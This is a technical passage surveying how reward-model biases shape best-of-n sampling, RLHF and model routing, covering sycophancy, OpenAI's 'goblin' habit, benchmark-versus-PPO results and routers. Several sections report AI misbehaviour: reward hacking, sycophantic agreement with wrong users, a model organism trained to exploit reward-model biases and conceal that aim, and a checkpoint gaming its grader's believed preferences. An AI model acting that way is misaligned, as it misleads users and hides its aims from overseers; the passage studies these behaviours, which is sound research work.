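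A reward model can have a strong bias and still meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues found that ArmoRM chose the bold version in 98% of matched pairs, yet it produced the largest gain on school mathematics in Huang, Block and colleagues' experiment. Bold text does not affect whether a sum is right. A preference for confident answers would be more of a concern in mathematics if wrong solutions were worded more confidently than right ones.

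Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *BiasReducer* that selection can be both biased and useful. They edited only the last layer of a reward model to reduce its response to features such as length and agreement with the user. Best-of-n with the edited model returned less padded and less sycophantic answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality as similar. Selecting with the original scores had therefore added padding and flattery without much changing overall quality, at least by that judge's ratings.

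The policy also has to produce good answers often enough for selection to find them. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, 16 samples contain a correct solution 56% of the time, so even a mediocre reward model can improve on a single sample. If the policy is right 95% of the time, selection can add little, and a large batch mostly adds chances to pick a wrong answer with an inflated score.

A developer can look for a safe $n$ by scoring a large pool of answers whose true quality is known and calculating the expected true quality for each $n$. Stopping at the first peak is risky because expected quality can fall and then rise to a higher peak. Suppose an answer is good only if its score falls between the 45th and 55th percentiles or between the 98th and 99th. The chance of returning a good answer is then 11% with one sample, 12% with 2, 8% with 6, 25% with 64 and 7% with 256. This example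 contradicts the claim by Khalaf and colleagues that, for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, expected true quality either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or has a single turning point. Their claim does hold if average quality rises with the score up to some level and falls after it.

Their experiments show that mis-scoring a small fraction of the top answers can hurt best-of-n sampling. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relation between score and true quality for only the top 5%. From about 50 samples, a softer selection rule, which sometimes returns a lower-scoring answer, gave around 10% more true reward than best-of-n. A batch of 50 contains at least one of the mis-scored answers 92% of the time.

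## What reinforcement learning does with a biased score

Unlike best-of-n sampling, RLHF changes the policy itself, so a feature that slightly raises the score becomes more common with training. The policy may also produce that feature on prompts where it didn't raise the score. Under the standard objective, a feature's average changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score.

### The covariance rule

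Write $\eta = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimisation, where $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, and $\pi_\eta$ for the optimal policy at that strength, which weights each answer's reference probability by $e^{\eta r}$. A small increase in $\eta$ raises the probability of every answer that scores above the policy's current average and lowers the probability of the rest:

$$\frac{d\pi_\eta}{d\eta} = \pi_\eta\,\big(r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[r]\big).$$

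Multiplying by any feature $g$ and adding up over all answers gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\eta}(g, r).$$

Shapira and colleagues prove this as a step in their analysis of sycophancy. The covariance is across the answers that the policy at that strength gives to one prompt, so it changes as training proceeds. Training can change a feature even if the reward model doesn't respond to it directly. If only length affects the score, but longer answers contain more lists, training will also increase the number of lists.

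Suppose a user says that 7 × 8 is 54, and the policy can either agree or correct the user. The reference policy agrees 20% of the time. Agreeing scores 0.41 higher than correcting, the gap a Bradley-Terry model learns when 60% of raters prefer agreement. The odds of agreeing are then $0.25 \times 1.5^{1/\beta}$.

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Answers that agree |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
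| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% |

If $p$ is the share of answers that agree, the covariance is $0.41\,p(1-p)$. It starts at 0.065, peaks at 0.10 when the policy agrees half the time, and falls to 0.025 when it agrees 94% of the time. By then the policy agrees far more often than the 60% of the time that raters preferred agreement.

In this example, best-of-16 would return the agreeing answer 97% of the time, however small its lead in score. Under RLHF, the result depends on the size of the lead. With a lead of 0.01 and $\beta = 0.1$, agreement would rise only from 20% to 22%.

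### When training increases sycophancy

A real prompt has many agreeing answers and many corrections, and scores vary within each group. Shapira and colleagues prove that the optimal policy agrees more often than the reference policy exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections. When optimisation is weak, this condition reduces to the agreeing answers having a higher mean score.

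Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores, so it can reduce a behaviour that weaker optimisation increases. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, and one correction in ten is excellent and scores 4, while the rest score 0. Agreeing answers have the higher mean score, 1 against 0.4 for corrections. If the reference policy agrees half the time, agreement rises to 52% at $\beta = 4$ but falls to 30% under the stronger optimisation at $\beta = 1$, because the policy produces more of the excellent corrections.

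Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in mean scores to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. This average can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief in the prompt.

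Their experiments used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by giving a language model opposite instructions, then scored them all with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-n with answers from a different language model agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

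The evidence on training itself is more limited. A model trained with PPO agreed with users more often than the version it started from, but this comparison covers only one pair of models. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to support the user may also have made the agreeing answers warmer or more assertive, so part of the measured gap could be a response to style. Because these reward models favoured corrections on most prompts, the results don't imply that RLHF must make a policy more sycophantic overall.

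The proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from agreeing answers when the user is wrong:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}\right\},$$

where each $M$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ in that group under the reference policy. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the result is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. In the two-answer example the penalty is 0.41 at any $\beta$, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 20%. The correction therefore stops training from adding sycophancy but leaves whatever the reference policy already had.

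To apply the penalty, a developer must detect agreement and know when the user is wrong. During training, the developer can use questions with known answers to tell when the user is wrong. Detecting agreement is harder, because a policy trained with the penalty may learn to endorse a claim through selective framing that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not train a policy with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a similar agreement signal.

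### Reaching rare answers

If the reference policy agrees with the false sum in only 1 of 1,000 answers, best-of-16 returns an agreeing answer at most 1.6% of the time. With the same score gap of 0.41, the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 0.05$ agrees 77% of the time.

This makes over-optimisation easier to reach. In the earlier example where the score is accuracy plus length and true quality is $q - 0.4s^2$, the optimal policy's average accuracy and average length both rise by $1/\beta$ standard deviations. Average true quality is

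$$\frac{1}{\beta} - 0.4 - \frac{0.4}{\beta^2},$$

which peaks at 0.23 when $\beta = 0.8$ and is back at its untrained value of −0.40 when $\beta = 0.4$. Best-of-n needed nearly 10,000 samples to do that much harm. At $\beta = 0.2$ average quality is −5.4, far below anything that a feasible number of samples could produce.

Real training moves towards the optimum gradually, which makes rare answers harder to reach. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified policy that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect training over a limited time. An answer's influence on each update is proportional to its probability, so an answer the policy almost never gives has almost no influence, however high its score. But the guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues. A policy can also reach a rare kind of answer in steps,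 for example by gradually lengthening its answers, if each step scores higher than the last.

How much reinforcement learning expands the range of answers a model can find also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to mathematics problems at different stages of a model's development. Training directly from a pretrained checkpoint raised both the share of problems solved in one attempt and the share solved within 32 attempts, which suggests that the model could find a wider range of solutions. Training after supervised fine-tuning, the usual starting point for RLHF, mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

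### How a habit spreads: OpenAI's goblins

The covariance rule treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change on prompts where training applies no reward. But a neural network produces all its answers with the same parameters, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others. In Shang and colleagues' simplified model, rewarding one answer also makes other answers with similar internal features more likely. Their model has only one prompt, but it is reasonable to expect the same effect between prompts.

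OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The rise didn't look alarming at the time, but GPT-5.4 brought a bigger one.

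Goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which came with instructions for the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The instructions alone could explain some of this difference.

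To find out whether training was responsible, OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This comparison controls for the prompt but not for other differences between the answers. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful, so the reward may have been responding to the playfulness it was designed to encourage. By the covariance rule, training would make mentions of goblins more common whether the reward favoured the words themselves or the playfulness. OpenAI doesn't say whether a scalar reward model or a prompted judge supplied the reward.

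Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions, which is the best evidence that the habit spread. OpenAI thinks reuse of the model's own text then reinforced the habit. Some rewarded answers contained it, the model produced it more often, and some of the model's answers became data for later supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of frogs were legitimate.

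OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. This is consistent with the model learning the habit from fine-tuning data, though OpenAI doesn't report a run without that data. For its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the prompt twice included an instruction not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

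Best-of-n sampling alone could not have caused this spread. Training's tendency to spread behaviour can also be useful. In another experiment, OpenAI added a small amount of data rewarding beneficial traits to an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run, and behaviour improved on prompts well beyond those in that data.

### Why benchmarks predict best-of-n better than PPO

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's performance in each of its uses. For best-of-n, they had the fine-tuned model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and had 113 reward models choose among them. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average performance of its chosen answers. They used a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got so many right that the choice mattered less. The correlation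 may therefore be lower when a stronger model writes the answers.

They then trained the same Tulu model by PPO with 17 of their reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained by DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
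| Tulu-based, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column. Among the nine matched reward models, benchmark accuracy made almost no difference to PPO results. A reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 60.2, while one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. The Llama-based reward models scored highest on the benchmark and chose the best answers in best-of-n, but training with them lost most or nearly all of the gain from PPO. Four other benchmark scores showed the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

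Malik and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch in lineage or in training prompts. The most direct evidence on lineage comes from reward models trained on the same Tulu preference data with the same settings. Policies trained with two Tulu-based reward models scored 59.5 and 60.3, while a policy trained with a Llama-based reward model scored 56.4, even though that reward model scored about ten points higher on the benchmark. Both lineages descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in later fine-tuning. Reward models also slightly favour text from their own lineage, which may contribute to the gap, but the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism.

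One possible explanation is the spread of the scores. Setting $g = r$ in the covariance rule shows that the average score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under the policy. A reward model that ranks a policy's answers perfectly but gives them almost identical scores will therefore train the policy slowly, while best-of-n is unaffected because it uses only the ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for this reason, different starting policies can need different reward models even when the policies are equally good. The scale of the scores alone probably doesn't explain Malik and colleagues' result. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325 has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying every score difference by about 1.5, and the gap between lineages remained after this reduction.

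Another possibility is that benchmarks count the wrong errors. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer worth 0 in 39% of cases, a mediocre one worth 0.5 in 60%, and an excellent one worth 1 in 1%, so its average reward is 0.31. In a simple version of Shang and colleagues' model, each answer gets a push equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The push is 0.114 for the mediocre answer and only 0.007 for the excellent one, so the policy shifts towards the mediocre answer and can keep favouring it for a long time. If a reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer would get an upward push. This error would help training but lower the reward model's benchmark score. Measures of accuracy that allow for such effects usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was still sometimes weak.

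The benchmark may also test the wrong subject. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models, using GRPO, a related reinforcement learning algorithm. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on a cultural awareness benchmark, which matched the tasks, explained more than 60%. These reward models had different base models, so lineage can't have outweighed accuracy in that experiment.

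Lineage also can't explain why reward models built on the same base model lead to different results under PPO. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trained several from one 3-billion-parameter Llama model with different loss functions. Three performed similarly in best-of-n, but two of those quickly made the policy worse during PPO, as judged by a larger reward model. The likely cause is reward hacking, where the policy learns to produce low-quality answers that score highly. Best-of-n can fail to reveal a reward model's flaw if the reference policy seldom produces the answers that trigger it.

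Generative judges can fail in the same way. *R-Align* (2026) used two judges with similar benchmark accuracy to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, and the reward rose steadily with either one. But with RRM-32B, the policy's performance collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. The other judge came from the Qwen3 family, like the policy, so shared lineage could explain the difference. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes and found that the policy tended to write longer answers to raise its score from a 7-billion-parameter model, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. A reward model's vulnerability to this kind of hacking mattered more for the final policy than its RewardBench score did.

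These explanations are compatible, and no experiment here separates all of them. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model and prompts, rather than use the published model directly. A short training run with the intended policy would test a reward model more directly than any benchmark, though it might end before reward hacking begins.

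### Exploiting biases that training never rewarded

OpenAI's model learned one rewarded habit. A policy might instead learn a more general aim, to do whatever reward models score highly. In 2025, Anthropic researchers deliberately built a model with this aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) replicated this model using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

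The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 reward model biases, such as higher ratings for recipes that contain chocolate. They then had it write several answers per prompt, with and without instructions to exploit the biases, and used a language model to count how many biases each answer exploited. Using DPO, they trained the model to prefer answers with high counts. They reserved five biases for testing and filtered out training examples where those applied.

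DPO made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often. Supervised fine-tuning on only the high-scoring answers made it exploit the trained biases more but the held-out ones less. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter missed some examples where the answer could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't, so imitating them taught the model not to exploit it. DPO learns from the contrast between better- and worse-scoring answers, and in these pairs the general difference was whether the answer exploited biases at all. After further training to conceal the aim, the model almost never revealed it under automated questioning.

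The model had read about the held-out biases in the documents, so it didn't have to discover them. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead introduced new biases in the prompt, the Llama model exploited those attributed to a reward model only slightly more than those attributed to other evaluators, and the margins of error largely overlapped. The experiment also used DPO with a planted aim, so it shows that a policy can generalise this way but doesn't show that ordinary RLHF produces such a policy.

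In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for the same tendency in models from ordinary training. OpenAI describes fine-tuning a model on documents that treat a claim about its grader's preferences as true, so that the model comes to believe it, and then measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Apollo Research reports that production reinforcement learning made behaviour more sensitive to such beliefs. In one example, a stray block of metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and a late training checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number.

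## Choosing among the outputs of different models

A developer with several language models can use a reward model to choose between them in two ways. The developer can score an answer from each model and return the highest-scoring one, or use the scores to train a router that picks a model from the prompt alone. Scoring answers takes a lot of compute because every model has to answer every prompt. A router runs only one model, but it relies on each model's average score, and averaging removes the noise that would otherwise partly hide a small bias towards one model.

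### How a small bonus decides the choice

Suppose model $m$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the reward model's score is

$$r(x,y) = f(x) + q(x,y) + b_m,$$

where $f(x)$ is the prompt's offset, $q$ is true quality and $b_m$ is a bonus for the way model $m$ writes. If models A and B answer the same prompt, $f(x)$ cancels from the comparison but $b_B - b_A$ doesn't.

Preference data may not determine this bonus. If both answers in every training pair come from the same model, $b_m$ cancels from the loss, just as the offset does. Pairs from different models do determine it, but then any preference the annotators have for one model's style becomes part of the score.

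Two models, A and B, are equally good on every prompt, but the reward model adds 0.3 to B's scores because of its style. Each model's scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With one answer from each, the score difference has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so B wins with probability $\Phi(0.3/\sqrt{2})$, or 58%, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. B's advantage grows as each model contributes more answers, and a router that picks the model with the higher expected score always chooses B.

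| Method | Prompts on which B is chosen |
|---|---|
| One answer from each model | 58% |
| Best of 16 answers from each | 66% |
| Best of 256 answers from each | 72% |
| Router that follows expected score | 100% |

Users don't get worse answers here, because the models are equally good. But if B costs more to run, the developer pays more without getting better answers. In a router that subtracts a penalty for cost, the bonus has the same effect as reducing B's penalty by 0.3.

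The bonus does reduce quality when each model is better on some prompts. Suppose A's lead in average quality varies between prompts, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. An unbiased router would send half the prompts to each model. The biased one sends 84% to B, including the 34% of prompts on which A is better by less than 0.3. Each of these mistakes is small, but so is the benefit of routing, and together they remove 39% of what a perfect router would gain over always using one model. If the standard deviation is 1 instead, the same bonus removes only 4% of the gain. A style bonus therefore removes a larger share of the gain when the models are similar in quality on most prompts.

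### Evidence that reward models favour some models' writing

In an appendix to *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher ratings to text from the language model they were built on. The team used reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen to score eight models' answers to 977 chat prompts. The reward models use different scales, so the researchers compared each answer's rank among the eight.

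Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or in Tulu's case its lineage, slightly higher than other reward models did. Training data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. But the effect of the base model remained within each of these two groups.

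Comparing reward models with one another removes the effect of any quality difference that all of them detect equally well. If Qwen's answers were the best, every reward model should rank them high, but some reward models may recognise merits that others miss. With the same training data, a Qwen-based reward model scored 71.6% on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 and a Llama-based one scored 61.7%. A Qwen-based reward model might therefore rank a correct Qwen solution higher because it recognises that the solution is correct. Mathematical ability probably explains little of a result on chat prompts, but differences in factual knowledge could have the same effect. A reward model might also share its base model's misconceptions and so fail to mark down answers that contain them, which would be an artefact, but not a stylistic one.

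Fein and colleagues measured sensitivity to style more directly, by asking how typical a text is of a particular language model. They started with the log-probability that model $m$ gives to an answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes:

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}.$$

Dividing by bytes makes models that split text into different tokens comparable. A high value could just mean that the text is easy to predict, so they subtracted the median value for the other models in the panel:

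$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x).$$

Suppose a 500-byte answer has a log-probability of −300 under one Llama model, or −0.60 per byte, and the median under the other models is −0.68 per byte. The difference of +0.08 means the answer is more typical of that Llama model than of the rest. A stock phrase that is equally predictable under every model would have a difference of zero.

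The panel had ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The texts were 4,800 answers, two to each of 2,400 prompts from real users, drawn from a dataset that 24 language models had helped to write. Fein and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and each reward model's score. Averaged over the panel and ignoring sign, the correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for all five reward models. Each reward model also had positive or negative correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size with individual language models. Squared, those correlations account for 4% to 16% of the variance in the ranks, compared with about 1% for the average correlation. The correlations remained significant with other ways of normalising the probabilities and with different panels.

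A style effect that explains only 2% of the variance in individual scores can decide every choice a router makes between equally good models. The bonus of 0.3 in the example would produce a correlation of only 0.15 between the score and which model wrote the answer, which is comparable to the correlations above. The comparison is rough because the two correlations measure slightly different things.

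This experiment doesn't isolate an artefact either, because the 24 models presumably differ in quality, and an answer that resembles a strong model's writing may be better for the same reasons that the strong model's answers are. The correlations also pool answers to different prompts, which roughly tripled the average correlation in the same researchers' test of length. The dataset has two answers to each prompt, so repeating the calculation on the differences within each pair would remove any offset the prompt adds to both. Controlling for quality would require answers that independent raters judge equally good. Tests of that kind have given mixed results for language models acting as judges. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them.

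### Picking among finished answers

In *Routing to the Expert*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested both ways of choosing on the same six models. All six had 13 billion parameters and were derived from Llama, and they included a general assistant (WizardLM), a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist. Five rankers, including the reward models QwenRM and UltraRM, picked from the six finished answers to each prompt. The researchers also trained a router, Zooter, on QwenRM's scores.

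GPT-4 graded the answers on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which consist of general requests. The last column of the table averages the scores on three benchmarks with checkable answers, which cover academic subjects, school mathematics and programming.

| Method | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Llama-2-Chat | 0.91 | 6.72 | 32.3 |
| Always WizardLM | 0.89 | 7.15 | 44.2 |
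| QwenRM picks an answer | 0.92 | 7.26 | 38.6 |
| UltraRM picks an answer | 0.92 | 7.18 | 40.1 |
| Zooter picks a model | 0.93 | 7.11 | 34.2 |
| Perfect picks | 0.98 | 8.25 | 75.3 |

Picking answers with either reward model earned slightly higher grades from GPT-4 than using any single model. On the checkable questions, both reward models and the other three rankers did worse than always using WizardLM. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have scored 75.3, so the reward models often failed to choose a correct answer that was available. They did have some ability to find correct answers, since they beat random picking, which would have scored 34.5, the average of the six models.

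The gap between the two kinds of result could arise because the reward models and GPT-4 favor the same styles, which would raise GPT-4's grades without making more answers correct. It could also come from the reward models' weakness in mathematics and programming, which is Lu and colleagues' explanation. All of these models date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current reward model would pick. They do show that a method can improve a judge's grades without improving correctness.

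### Predicting the score before there is an answer

To train Zooter, Lu and colleagues collected answers from all six models to about 48,000 prompts and scored them with QwenRM. For each prompt, they used a softmax to convert the six scores to shares that add up to 100%, which cancels any offset common to all six. They then trained a network with 86 million parameters to predict those shares from the prompt. At run time, Zooter sends each prompt to the model with the largest predicted share.

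Scoring one answer per model gives a noisy label. The researchers reduced the noise by tagging prompts by topic and task, then blending each prompt's scores with the average scores for its tags. The best blend gave the prompt's own scores a weight of only 30%, and the tag averages alone worked better than the individual scores alone. Much of what the router could usefully learn was therefore which model scores well on which kind of prompt. Averaging over a tag doesn't remove a style bonus, though, because every score includes it.

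Lu and colleagues report that Zooter beat the best single model on average, by which they mean Llama-2-Chat. But WizardLM did better than both on their measure, average rank over 26 tasks (lower is better). It averaged 1.83, compared with 1.94 for Zooter and 2.23 for Llama-2-Chat. On questions with checkable answers, Zooter scored 34.2, about what random routing would score.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues simplified this approach by predicting each model's expected score separately. Their five models were two sizes of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and the older Gemma 7B. They used an off-the-shelf embedding model to turn each prompt into 1,024 numbers. For each language model, they then fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that discourages large coefficients, to predict the score from those numbers. They fitted the regressions on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half.

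The regressions were best at predicting scores from OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model. They explained only 29% to 45% of the variance in scores from GRM-2B and 22% to 44% in scores from InternLM's reward model. Within single categories of prompt, some predictions were worse than guessing the category's average. But routing requires predicting only the differences between language models' scores, and the regressions did that well enough. They predicted which of two language models would score higher about as well as a classifier trained directly on that pair. They are also easier to extend, because adding a sixth language model requires one more regression instead of five more pairwise classifiers.

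The resulting router balanced score and cost about as well as a version of Zooter trained on the same data. Hasanaliyev and colleagues infer that Zooter works because expected scores are predictable. With all three reward models, both routers did better than choosing a model at random or always using any one model.

The measure of success was regret, which is the expected score of the best model for a prompt minus that of the model the router chose. The same reward model supplied the scores for training and for calculating regret, so the test can't detect a bias in that reward model. In the two-model example, sending every prompt to B gives zero regret and sending every prompt to A gives a regret of 0.3, although the two models' answers are equally good. One of the three reward models was the DeBERTa model that strongly favoured long mathematics solutions in Fein and colleagues' tests. If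 one language model usually writes longer answers, a regression trained on DeBERTa's scores will predict higher scores for it, and choosing it will lower the measured regret.

A model's expected score also doesn't reflect how much its answers vary. A model that usually writes poor answers and occasionally a superb one can have a higher average than a reliable model that would win most single comparisons. Hasanaliyev and colleagues prove that this can't happen to a large extent when the gap between the averages is large relative to the spread of the scores.

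### Routers judged on correct answers

Hasanaliyev and colleagues ran a second test without a reward model. They used 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The pool contained two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. The router again gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than fixed or random choices, and this time it also beat Zooter. It nearly matched a rule that picked the model with the best record in each question's subject.

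This shows that a linear predictor can learn which model is likely to be right. But the router in this test learned from the correct answers, so the result doesn't show that a router trained on a reward model's scores would send questions to the models that answer them correctly. Zooter's score on checkable questions is a closer test of this, and it was poor.

Even when trained on correctness labels, routers often gain little. *RouterEval* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) compared several routing methods using the recorded results of more than 8,500 models on 12 benchmarks. On MMLU, with three candidate models, the best learned router scored 74%, compared with 62% for random choice and 89% for perfect routing. In relative terms, the best learned router did 4% better than the best single candidate on MMLU but 3% worse on school mathematics. The candidate groups were chosen to maximize the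 score of perfect routing, so the gap between learned and perfect routing would be smaller for most pools. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 33 models and 21 datasets. Most methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

Choosing well would still help a lot. In *LLM Router* (2026), some models in a pool of frontier systems were right and others were wrong on 62% of the questions. It is hard to predict from the prompt which models will be right.

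The same answers can show a larger or smaller benefit from routing depending on how they are graded. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) had four Gemma 4 models answer the same questions, then graded the answers both by matching the chosen option to the answer key and by using a Gemma 4 model as judge. The table shows how many percentage points better the largest model did than the smallest under each method.

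| Benchmark | By the judge | By the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 15.9 | 28.9 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 50.7 | 40.4 |

On MedQA, the judge scored the largest model 5.5 points above its accuracy and the smallest 4.8 points below, giving the largest a bonus of about 10 points over the smallest. Garg and Sagtani attribute the high marks to confident, well-structured medical prose that earned full credit even when the chosen option was wrong. On MMLU, the judge scored every model below its accuracy, and the largest furthest below, which amounts to a penalty of 13 points. A single correction for each model would therefore not have worked on both benchmarks.

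Style is only part of the explanation. A length limit cut off 65% of the MMLU answers and 57% of the MedQA answers, and the judge tended to mark incomplete answers down. The answer-key figures leave out answers with no recognisable option, and on MMLU the smallest model gave such answers more than twice as often as the largest. The judge was a prompted language model, so a scalar reward model might make different errors.

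A router trained on such labels would learn the distortion. When the large model picks the right option but the judge doesn't give it full marks, the training data no longer show any benefit from using that model. Garg and Sagtani trained routers on the judge's labels, and those routers sent nearly every prompt to the smallest model. But they did so because the smallest model was the labelled choice for 79% of the training prompts, and routers trained on shuffled labels behaved the same way.

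### Correcting preference labels with a small trusted sample

Correctness labels are scarce for open-ended requests, so a router for these requests is likely to need preference labels. *Meta-Router* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate the error in the preference labels, and then corrects the remaining preference labels.

They consider an expensive model and a cheap one. For a query $q$, let $m(q)$ be the expensive model's average advantage according to trusted labels, such as experts' ratings, and $\eta(q)$ its average advantage according to preference labels. The bias is the shift between them:

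$$\Delta(q) = m(q) - \eta(q).$$

Suppose preference labels put the expensive model 0.4 ahead on questions about medication, but trusted labels for similar questions put it only 0.1 ahead. The shift is −0.3, so the method subtracts 0.3 from the preference labels on such questions. It then trains the router on both the trusted and corrected labels. The router uses the expensive model when the predicted advantage exceeds a threshold that reflects its extra cost.

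The difficulty is that each query has only one kind of label, so nobody observes the shift directly. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a problem of causal inference, in which getting a trusted label rather than a preference label is like getting a treatment rather than a placebo. One of their two methods, the R-learner, first predicts each query's label $o$ without regard to its source, giving $\gamma(q)$. It also estimates the probability $p(q)$ that a query like this one has a trusted label. With $t = 1$ for a trusted label and $t = 0$ for a preference label,

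$$o - \gamma(q) = \big(t - p(q)\big)\,\Delta(q) + \text{noise}.$$

If trusted labels on medication questions tend to be lower than predicted, and preference labels tend to be higher, the shift for those questions is negative. Any standard regression method can estimate $\Delta$ as a function of the query.

The researchers tested this on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote detailed marking criteria. The expensive model was Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheap one was Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5-mini produced the trusted labels by scoring each answer against the physicians' criteria. It also produced the preference labels by choosing the better of two answers, given only the question and the answers. Each run set aside 500 queries for testing and used 100, 500 or 1,000 trusted labels, with preference labels for the remaining queries.

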